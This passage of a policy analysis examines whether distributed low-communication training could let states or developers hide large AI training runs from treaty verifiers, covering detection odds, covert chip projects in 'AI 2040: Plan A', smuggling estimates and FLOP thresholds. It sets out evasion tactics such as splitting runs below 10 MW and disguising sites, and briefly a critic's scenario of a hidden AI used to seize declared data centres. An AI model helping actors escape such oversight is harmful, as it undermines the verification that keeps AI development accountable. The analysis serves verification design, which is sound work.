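A developer who could not hide a large run at one site might split it across many smaller ones. For most of AI's history this was impractical, because the chips in a run had to exchange data too often for ordinary long-distance links. Newer methods need far less communication, and several groups have used them to train models over the public internet. Those models were small enough that they could have been trained in a single modest building. Whether splitting helps to hide a larger run depends on how much harder sites are to recognise as they get smaller, since every extra site gives a verifier another chance to find the run.

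### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, each group of chips usually holds a full copy of the model, and the groups must combine their results after every step before any can continue. They exchange gradients, which list how each of the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change.

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so exchanging it over a slow link takes a long time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates this time for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that was trained in about 235,000 steps. Over a household connection that uploads 60 megabits a second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

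Adding chips makes the problem worse because each step finishes sooner, leaving less time to move the data. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, three-month runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 40 times Grok 4's estimated training compute, would be inefficient for this reason.

### Synchronising less often

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) traces the newer methods to a 2019 technique called local SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model step by step). Each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites average their parameters. This cuts communication by a factor of H, but the copies diverge between averaging rounds.

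In 2023 Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which combines the copies more carefully. After H steps, the sites calculate:

Δ = average over all sites of (shared parameters at the start − the site's own parameters now)

They then treat Δ as a gradient and use it to update the shared model, with some momentum from earlier rounds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) says this gives much better models than plain averaging. Epoch AI notes that DiLoCo's inventors could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

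DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, so the links between sites are idle most of the time and then overloaded. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different steps while the chips keep calculating, but every site must still wait for the slowest. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, removes that requirement. A central program merges updates from whichever sites have sent them, and a site that has failed catches up later.

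These methods may waste some computing, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one copy of the model to eight wastes the equivalent of a third of the computing. If the trend continued, 10,000 copies would need six times as many FLOP for the same result. But Douillard and colleagues found that eight copies matched ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. In November 2026, researchers were still working to limit the loss of quality as copies multiply (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, *SPICE*), so the problem is not solved for large numbers of sites.

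### Epoch AI's 10 GW design

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes between large companies that train across several of their own clusters and communities that train over the internet. The two would look very different to a verifier.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is a study of the first kind. Few places in the United States could supply 10 GW to one site, but many gas-fired power stations stand idle for most of the year. Epoch AI chose 23 of them in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 MW to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre.

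The sites would hold about 3.7 million chips and complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. To test the idea under hard conditions, Epoch AI assumed that the sites would synchronise after every step and train a model of 72 trillion parameters. Each step would take just under five seconds. To delay the run by no more than 5 per cent, the sites would have a quarter of a second to exchange gradients:

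exchange time = (72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second) + 0.024 seconds ≈ 0.22 seconds

The last term is the time light needs to travel round the ring. Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that the network would still cost only $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and the rest for switches. The buildings alone would cost about $90 billion. The run would take at most five days longer than it would at a single site.

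This is Epoch AI's calculation, and nobody has tried anything close to it. Epoch AI assumed that the problems of coordinating chips inside each data centre had been solved, even though the run exceeds its earlier limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The nearest precedent it cites is a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

Epoch AI's 23-site design would do little to hide a run. Even its smallest site, at about 300 MW, would need a substation and a lot of cooling equipment. If a verifier had only a 20 per cent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it would still have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Workers would also have to bury thousands of kilometres of fibre, mostly along major roads. Epoch AI was focused on power supply, and only a footnote mentions that very small data centres offer little advantage "except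 perhaps for concealing them".

Companies may also have ordinary reasons to split a run across sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that spreading power demand over several counties or states makes it easier to find enough electricity. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus while they can get the power for it, and to link several only at larger scales. If they do, a verifier could not treat linked data centres as suspicious in themselves.

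### What developers have actually trained

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The regions exchanged data at 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide, so a similar run would not need new fibre that a verifier might notice. The same announcement gives a figure of 0.84 gigabits a second for eight data centres, compared with 198 for ordinary training, but the lower figure comes from a simulation.

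Douillard and colleagues also simulated hardware failures among as many as 2.4 million chips, though their real experiments used thousands. Their longest run trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (word fragments). That took about 3 × 10²² FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a model of 72 billion parameters from the start-up Covenant AI. Outside participants trained it over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in return for rewards paid through a blockchain. In March 2026 the researchers called it the largest run of its kind. At most 20 participants contributed to any one update, with an average of 16.9, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The machines spent about 94.5 per cent of their time computing, compared with 82 per cent for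 INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet run with 10 billion parameters. The finished model did about as well on standard tests as a Meta model of similar size from 2023, though the two differed in data and training methods.

Rahman puts the Covenant run at 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Under the assumptions used here, a single site could have done it in 90 days with about a quarter of a megawatt. A site of that size is already hard to tell from an office, so an evader would gain nothing by splitting such a run. The experiment shows that the method works with a fairly large model and slow links, but it is much weaker evidence about a run that needs 100 MW.

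Epoch AI calculates that training runs conducted over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. It thinks frontier-scale training over the internet is technically feasible, but doubts that the small companies running these projects will assemble enough chips this decade, because they depend on chips owned by others. A state that already owned enough chips would not need to recruit other owners.

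Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are also easier to spread across sites than the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Machines can produce these attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need constant updates. Epoch AI reports that INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning project, coordinated more than 800 machines. As developers use more of their computing for reinforcement learning, the need for fast links will constrain them less.

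Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety organisation, built a model to estimate how much efficiency a training run loses when it is split across small sites with slow links. He concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed the FLOP limits in existing laws and proposed treaties using sites too small to be covered by any proposed registration rule. But he fitted the main terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the AI model, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times more copies. He considers the general conclusion robust but the precise values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

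### When splitting lowers the chance of detection

Suppose each site has the same detection probability, p, and finding one has no effect on the chance of finding another. The chance of finding at least one of n sites is then:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to a run that needs 100 MW in total. The values of p are invented for illustration.

| Sites | Power of each | Chance of finding each | Chance of finding at least one |
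|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 MW | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 MW | 30% | 97% |
| 100 | 1 MW | 2% | 87% |
| 100 | 1 MW | 0.5% | 39% |

Splitting the run across ten sites makes each one much harder to find than the original single site, but makes the verifier more likely to find at least one. With a hundred sites, the result depends on a difference between two small probabilities. To keep a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one site, the verifier would need a 21 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites, but only a 2.3 per cent chance of finding each of a hundred.

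A change of scale gives the general condition. Let p(P) be the chance of finding a site that draws power P, and define:

h(P) = −ln(1 − p(P))

This quantity is zero when a site cannot be found and grows without limit as detection becomes certain. It is convenient because it adds up across independent sites. A run that draws P at one site has a total of h(P), and the same run at n equal sites has a total of n × h(P ÷ n). Splitting therefore helps the evader only if:

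n × h(P ÷ n) < h(P)

If h were proportional to power, splitting would make no difference. Splitting helps the evader only if h rises more than proportionally with power between the smaller site size and the larger one. In the table, h is 2.30 for the 100 MW site and 0.36 for a 10 MW site. Power falls by a factor of ten but h falls by a factor of only about six and a half, so splitting hurts the evader. In the last row, power falls by a factor of 100 and h by a factor of about 460, so splitting helps.

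If sites become much harder to tell from ordinary buildings below somewhere around 10 MW, splitting a run would do little to hide it unless every site drew less than that. Dividing a 3 GW run into ten sites of 300 MW would probably just give the verifier ten conspicuous targets. Getting every site below 10 MW would take more than 300 sites.

The table also leaves out the computing that splitting may waste. If the loss that Epoch AI calculates continued in the same way, a run on a hundred sites would need about 2.5 times as much computing. The evader could use 250 sites, which would raise the chance that at least one is found from the 39 per cent in the last row to 71 per cent, or run the original hundred for longer. Rahman allows his evader about two years. If each site had a 0.5 per cent chance of discovery every 90 days, the chance of finding at least one of the hundred in that time would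 be 98 per cent. The real figure would be lower because repeated looks at the same building are not independent.

Dispersal also makes random inspections more useful. Imagine 100,000 buildings that could each hold a 1 MW computing site. Inspectors who visited 2,000 of them at random would have a 2 per cent chance of finding a single hidden site, but an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of a hundred such sites. Eight teams, each visiting one building every working day, would take about a year. They would need access to every building they picked and enough time inside to recognise a computing site.

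Finding one site may not be enough to expose the run, however. A 1 MW computing site could belong to a university or an ordinary company, and Rahman notes that a regulator might be unable to prove that it is part of a larger run. If there were a hundred sites, each with a 2 per cent chance of being found, a verifier who needed to find three to convince other governments would succeed only about 32 per cent of the time.

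### Shared suppliers and shared blind spots

Real sites in a single project would not be independent, because the same people and companies would probably buy, install and repair the chips at many of them. Rahman argues that the number of people who could report a scattered project grows with the number of sites, whereas a small team could in principle run one secure facility. He expects whistleblower programmes to work well against companies but poorly against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another government's project.

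A shared supplier or employee gives the verifier an additional way in. If q is the chance of discovering the whole project through such a connection, the formula becomes:

1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

With a hundred sites and p at 0.5 per cent, a q of 30 per cent raises the chance of detection from 39 to 58 per cent. Spending on hardware could provide such a connection. In Rahman's model, the hardware for a split run costs millions of dollars at the lowest proposed limits and billions at 10²⁶ FLOP, and he thinks private buyers in market economies would struggle to make purchases that large unnoticed. Chip tracking works similarly because it follows the chips however many buildings they are in.

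The sites in any split run also have to communicate to combine their results, and Rahman expects that inspecting one site could yield evidence that exposes the rest. In the Covenant run, every participant could see where the others stored their updates. *Agora* (2026), a later system for training over the internet, has machines check one another's credentials directly, so each must be able to reach some of the others. However, both projects were open to outsiders and had no reason to hide these connections.

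Discovering one site might not stop the run. In Google's tests, Decoupled DiLoCo kept training after losing whole groups of chips. Rahman recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits to all suspected sites, because raiding them one by one would leave the others running.

Shared features can also protect the sites. If an evader used the same kind of building everywhere, a verifier who did not recognise one would probably miss them all. Suppose the disguise has a 50 per cent chance of working completely, and that if it fails, the verifier has a 4 per cent chance of finding each site. The average chance per site is still 2 per cent, as in the third row of the table, but the chance of finding at least one of a hundred sites falls from 87 per cent to 49 per cent. More sites would barely raise that chance, because it cannot exceed the 50 per cent chance that the disguise fails.

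A state could make a run easier to hide by splitting it across sites if it put every site on military land or controlled all the suppliers. A company would find this harder because its sites would deal with different utilities, landlords and local officials, any of whom might notice something the others had missed.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a successful low-communication run anywhere near 100 MW, or one that combined hundreds of copies of a large model. The efficiency loss at that scale could be small, as Google's results suggest, or large enough to require many more sites. A developer could measure the loss openly by repeating an ordinary large run with the newer methods, but this would be expensive.

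Researchers also don't know how strongly the discovery of one site is linked to the discovery of others. Past smuggling networks and secret weapons programmes might show how often one informant or invoice exposed a whole project, but researchers mostly know about the projects that were discovered.

The chance of finding a single small site would be hard to measure, even with a cooperative government. Suppose the government set up 100 disguised sites of 1 MW and asked analysts to search for them. If the analysts found exactly one, the result would fit a 2 per cent chance per site almost as well as a 0.5 per cent chance. Yet in the illustration, a verifier would probably catch a split run if the chance were 2 per cent and miss it if the chance were 0.5 per cent.

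## Whether only runs below the frontier can be hidden

A training run whose power draw could pass for an ordinary building's is well below the frontier, but a 300 MW run may not be. Whether a state could hide a frontier run therefore depends on how much power and how many chips it can conceal as the frontier advances. Even a hidden run that trails the frontier by years could produce a dangerous model.

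### What 10 MW can train

Under the assumptions used here, a site with 10 MW of IT power, or 13 MW including cooling and losses, holds about 7,700 H100s and completes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. That is close to the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI, gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. It is about a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The leading closed models of 2026 have no published compute estimates, so the gap may be much wider. If frontier runs had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year after Grok 4, about a hundred times what the 10 MW site can do. Poleg's estimate of the largest run's power draw suggests slower growth, but it depends on the same incomplete public data.

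A violator who ran the same site for two years would complete 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With chips as efficient as those in Abilene, and 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the site would complete about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Grok 4. A limit of 10 MW would therefore do more to delay a run of that size than to prevent it. But during those two years, frontier runs could grow larger and the verifier could find the site.

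Matching a developer's largest run is also easier than keeping up with the developer, which uses most of its computing for experiments. A hidden project could skip many of these experiments if it copied a published method, but not if it had to discover the method itself. A state with 300 MW might therefore be able to repeat last year's frontier run but not keep up with the companies.

### The covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

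The nonprofit AI Futures Project has tried to model how far a hidden project would fall behind. In July, the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast.

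Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that sales records from companies such as Nvidia should lead to most of the others. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way. They would move these chips to data centres open to the other side's auditors and post inspectors at chip factories to make sure new chips went there too.

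Alexander then assumes the worst case, in which China hides the remaining 1.5 per cent and uses it to build military AI. The project calculates that these chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace. Because they are describing the same plan, their figure is not independent support for it.

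A supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. As readers quoted it in online discussions, the supplement estimates with 80 per cent confidence that the effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Alexander's 1.5 per cent is just above this range. The readers gave the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply on behalf of the project added that this figure did not yet account for detection.

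In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than the quoted median of 1.5 million. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them are used for AI research, so the declared research effort has about 200 times the capacity of the hidden one. With the median figure, the ratio would be about 67.

The AI Futures Project combines its estimate of hidden chips with a model of AI progress in which computing capacity is a key driver. One reader worked out that the hidden project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. The reader thought this was very late, because the deal takes effect in 2030, only about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence. The AI Futures Project replied that the hidden project is slow because it has so few chips.

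### How much power the hidden chips would need

The power needed per H100-equivalent is expected to fall quickly at Google's Omaha site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, or about 1.2 kW each. It projects that the site will have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kW each, in the third quarter of 2028.

The difference is larger between individual buildings. Epoch AI assigns each of the five a capacity of 79 MW, less than half of what the cooling towers on one Omaha building suggested. The first building opened in 2024 with about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The fifth, which Epoch AI expects in July 2028, should add about 400,000. If that projection is right, the same amount of power will support ten times as much computing capacity after a little over four years, an increase of about 1.7-fold a year.

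The table converts three sizes of hidden project at the site's current and projected averages.

| H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | IT power at 1.2 kW each | IT power at 0.44 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 600 MW | 220 MW |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.8 GW | 660 MW |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 3.6 GW | 1.3 GW |

Even the smallest project would need hundreds of megawatts at these averages. If it had only chips like those projected for Omaha's fifth building, it would need about 100 MW. But a state that diverts chips has to use whatever chips it can get, and older ones would raise the power needed.

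With 220 MW of IT power, the project could occupy one site of about 290 MW or about 29 sites of 10 MW each. The AI Futures Project thinks a covert project of this size would very likely be found eventually, though it is less sure of this than of its other conclusions. Its estimate of more than a decade applies to a project that survives.

### Objections to the model

The plan would make AI research public, including new training methods. Readers pointed out that a hidden team could then copy nearly every advance the declared companies made. The AI Futures Project accepts that this matters. It wants declared progress to come mainly from adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy, and new algorithms to arrive slowly. Publication is also supposed to slow new algorithms, because companies have less reason to pay for research that their competitors can use immediately.

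That incentive may be too weak. Researchers like to publish, and a company that publishes first may still profit from its head start. One commenter reported that a member of the project had conceded in a podcast interview that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Another commenter doubted that regulators could achieve this, because he expected them to receive many ambiguous complaints about foreign models and rarely think one worth a diplomatic confrontation. He guessed that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

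These objections challenge a central assumption of the model, that the hidden project progresses slowly because it learns little from others. The claim that a shortage of chips slows the project is easier to defend, because a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents can't run as many experiments as one with 100 million, however much it learns from published research.

A different objection is that the plan leaves too much hardware in the world. If the hidden project did build a more capable system than anyone else had, it could use that system to plan the seizure of declared data centres and robots, which the plan allows to multiply. The critic who raised this would rather dismantle the chip supply chain, so that a clever but small project would have nothing to take over. On this view, a 200-fold lead in declared chips provides less security than it appears to, because the hidden project could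 seize those chips.

The project also expects verification to improve by 2040, with reliable lie detectors and monitoring that protects commercial secrets. These would make it much harder to keep hundreds of engineers quiet. But a government deciding in 2030 whether to sign could not count on technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Chips that nobody has accounted for

A hidden run needs both chips and power, and whichever is scarcer limits its size. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the roughly one million AI chips with no traceable owner as an approximate upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That many chips would be enough for a frontier run, since a million H100s could complete 3.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, about six times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A single owner of all these chips would probably be limited more by the difficulty of hiding the electricity and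 heat than by the number of chips.

It may also be too low as an upper bound. Knowing which company owns a chip does not reveal where the chip is, and a government could order a company to move some of its chips to a secret site. The diversion effort in *AI 2040* works roughly this way, since it starts before the deal obliges anyone to declare anything. For a state that controls its own cloud companies, chips with known owners may matter more than chips whose owners are unknown.

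Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips can move without authorities stopping them. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total and 3 per cent of the world's. Together they could match Grok 4's estimated training compute in about 22 days, or in 50 days at the low end of the estimate, 290,000.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave a median of 700,000. The main uncertainty is what share of smuggling has been discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and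 corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 per cent.

A few large cases dominate the allegations. The largest concerns $2.5 billion of servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro, with chips equal to about 141,000 H100s. A single owner with all of them could have matched Grok 4's estimated compute in a little over 100 days. However, the indictment explicitly claims that only $510 million worth reached China, and it describes a network of brokers. Dealers told reporters of orders for 200 to 300 chips, and in one case 2,000. This suggests many separate buyers, although a government could later requisition their chips.

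Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show which buildings the servers went to.

Most of these chips probably serve ordinary companies, which might declare them under an agreement. The estimate is still a reason to doubt the figures in *AI 2040*, because smugglers appear to have moved more chips by the end of 2025 than the scenario's hidden project has several years later, and they did it without a state organising the whole effort.

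Old chips, however, soon shrink as a share of the world's computing. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that made up 3 per cent of the stock in 2025 would be 0.33 per cent of the scenario's 200 million. A hidden project would need a continuing supply of new chips to keep its share, and inspectors at the chip factories would be trying to stop that supply.

More efficient chips will probably make the supply of chips a tighter limit than the supply of power. 100 MW of IT power can run 77,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each. At the efficiency projected for Omaha's fifth building, it could run about 500,000 H100-equivalents. A state that could hide 100 MW could then power every chip in the scenario's covert project.

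### When being far behind is still dangerous

The gap between a hidden run and the frontier matters most if the fear is that one state will overpower another, because a state with the second-best AI might gain little from using it against a rival with better AI and far more chips. If the fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or that its developers could lose control of it, the model's own capability matters more than the gap. Better models elsewhere might help with defence, but they would not make the hidden model harmless.

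The scenario's covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of one per cent of the world total. In 90 days they could still complete about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times the estimate for Grok 4, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

CNAS, an American security think tank, described the same split in an earlier report on AI trends. CNAS expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier, but it also expected capabilities to spread quickly because better algorithms and hardware kept making older models cheaper to match.

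The time a small project needs to reach a fixed capability follows from the size of the gap and the yearly gain in efficiency:

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

The threefold yearly gain that Scher and Thiergart cite comes from better algorithms alone. Installing new chips every year would raise the gain to about fivefold for the same power supply. The table shows a range of yearly gains for the twentyfold gap between a 10 MW run and Grok 4 and for the 200-fold gap in *AI 2040*.

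| Gap | 1.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 7.4 years | 2.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 200-fold | 13.1 years | 4.8 years | 3.0 years |

At recent rates of progress, a 10 MW site could reach the capability of a model like Grok 4 in two to three years. The declared companies would have more capable models by then. But if Grok 4 was above an agreement's threshold for dangerous capability, the site's model would be dangerous too, even though it was behind the frontier.

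The table is much simpler than the AI Futures Project's model, but it suggests why that model allows more than a decade. A hidden project that gains only 1.5-fold a year needs 13 years to make up a 200-fold gap. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year and the project could copy every improvement, it would need less than five years. If regulation halved the pace, which the critic guesses is the most it could do, the project would need just under ten.

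Yearly gains are uncertain, and a small project might not get the full benefit because some new methods help only in very large training runs. One participant in the *AI 2040* discussion said, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, the times in the table are too short for a 10 MW site.

Alexander acknowledges that efficiency gains will eventually make this kind of agreement unworkable. Once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, he writes, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and states that don't trust each other could no longer rely on a deal. He thinks governments have a few decades at most, and might have much less without strong limits on research. For a 90-day run to match Grok 4 with 100 H100s instead of 160,000, efficiency would have to improve 1,600-fold. That would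 take about seven years if efficiency tripled every year, and 18 years if it improved 1.5-fold a year.

### Copied weights and leaked methods

A hidden project can also obtain a capable model without a large training run of its own, because anyone with a copy of a finished model's parameters can run it. At one byte per parameter, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a portable drive. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a warning that spies could steal models from even the most advanced American data centres, including OpenAI's Stargate project.

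A hidden project that stole a frontier model would match the frontier at first, and monitoring substations and chillers would not reveal the theft. The project would then fall behind unless it could steal the next model too. It would also need chips and electricity to run a stolen model, so its power supply would still limit how many copies it could run at once.

Another route is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement documents from the Chinese armed forces and finds that the military is buying models either trained on American chips or distilled from American models. Nobody had to hide a training run, because the developers worked openly and the military bought the results.

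A project that starts from a copied or openly published model can improve it through post-training, additional training that teaches a finished model new skills. One proposed treaty would forbid post-training above 10²³ FLOP. A run of that size takes 32 H100s for 90 days and draws about 54 kW, which is a thousandth of the power in the worked case and too little for any search for electrical equipment to detect.

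People disagree about how much danger such a small run could add. A violator gains little from a model that anyone can already download, and one of the strictest critics of *AI 2040* was content to leave widely used models in service. Extra training in a specific dangerous skill would be more worrying, as would a stolen model that its developer had judged too risky to release.

Leaked algorithms could have a larger effect than leaked weights because they improve every later run. The same critic wanted to restrict publication, fearing that researchers would eventually publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another participant replied that if Chinese and American officials sat in each other's laboratories, as the critic proposed, both governments would learn the method anyway and could each run it in secret. Neither proposal includes a way to detect a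 dangerous run that needs only ordinary equipment.

### When an agreement halts the frontier

*AI 2040* lets declared companies continue to grow, which helps keep hidden projects behind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead stop dangerous capabilities from advancing but keep existing applications available. A fixed frontier is much easier to overtake. If the frontier had stopped at Grok 4, a 10 MW project gaining threefold a year would catch up in under three years and then have the most capable model in the world.

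For this reason the proposed treaty also restricts research. Without the large companies' experiments and publications, the hidden team would have to find its own improvements. This would slow the violator as well as everyone else, but it is unknown by how much. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans on algorithmic progress among the questions they did not study.

In discussing its plan, the AI Futures Project gave an example of what could go wrong, in which governments had shut down AI development and dismantled the chip industry, but a covert project had kept 100,000 chips. By 2040 that project might have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient as those of 2030 and be only a few years from automating AI research. That gain of 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year is well below the recent rate, but it would make 100,000 chips as useful as one to ten million had been in 2030.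 The AI Futures Project thinks the same 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage if declared computing had continued to grow.

The critic who favoured dismantling the industry thought this unlikely. He put the chance that spies would discover the project at more than 70 per cent, and expected other states to bomb it if they did. He also believed that most chips fail after about five years of use, so a project with no new supply would have few working chips left by 2040. It could store some as spares, but it would then have fewer to train with in the meantime. And a government that had just helped to destroy the chip industry out of fear of AI might not want to build a dangerous system in secret.

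Another participant was less confident about that last point. However low the two governments set the limit, each could gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it. The temptation would be strongest under a complete halt, when even a modest hidden run could put one government ahead.

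## What the scaling implies for setting thresholds

A limit on AI training can be either a total limit, which caps the FLOP a developer may put into one model, or a rate limit, which caps the FLOP per second a cluster can perform. Electrical equipment is evidence of a cluster's rate, but to estimate a total, a verifier must also know how long the machines ran.

### Proposed limits in megawatts

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and meet extra safety duties, but may go ahead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), also recommended a worldwide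 cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

*Keep the Future Human*, a 2023 essay by Anthony Aguirre, revised in 2025, puts the cap a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP. It would also limit how fast a finished model may run, to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the speed limit with limits on training clusters, but Aguirre applies it to a model's output. They report that *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and several co-authors, sets bans at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

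*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s as example thresholds for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as a ban, which is stronger than the 2025 paper's wording.

The table converts the limits into IT power for H100s, with a 90-day run for the totals.

| Source | Reporting, approval or scrutiny | Ban |
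|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10²² FLOP (4 kW) | 10²⁴ FLOP (0.42 MW) |
| *Taking control* | Lower than the ban, no figure | 10²⁴ FLOP (0.42 MW) |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP (4.2 MW) | None based on FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (4.2 MW) or 10²⁰ FLOP/s (130 MW) | No firm figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP (4.2 MW) or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (0.13 MW) | 10²⁷ FLOP (420 MW) or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (13 MW) |
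| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP (4.2 MW) or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1.3 MW) | 10²⁷ FLOP (420 MW) or 10²⁰ FLOP/s of model output (130 MW) |

Most of these limits correspond to loads below 10 MW, where a computing site starts to look like an ordinary building. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which none of these sources chose as a limit, would need 42 MW. Only the bans at 10²⁷ FLOP correspond to a load of several hundred megawatts, and no proposal sets a limit so high that exceeding it would require a site of several gigawatts. Newer chips lower all these figures. With chips as efficient as those in Abilene, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need about 260 MW instead of 420 MW.

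### When a rate limit binds before a total

At the rate limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s in *A Narrow Path* and 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years. A developer who obeyed the rate limit could complete only about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year on one cluster. The total limit would therefore matter mainly for runs that combined several clusters.

Aguirre's reporting thresholds, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 10²⁵ FLOP, are closer together. A 10¹⁸ FLOP/s cluster would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer could plausibly cross either threshold first.

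The proposed treaty sets its rate limit in chips, requiring any group with more computing capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. According to the proposal, 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Under the assumptions used here, they would take 18 days and five years. Either way, somebody with 16 undeclared H100s could exceed the approval threshold within three weeks but would need years to break the ban.

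A rate limit also has to specify the number format, because an H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. Otherwise, a company could claim that its cluster was only half as fast as a verifier thought.

### The conflict between safety and visibility

A verifier who relies on power draw to detect training runs needs to set the limit above the largest run a violator could complete at a hidden site. The table shows how much training a hidden site of H100s could do.

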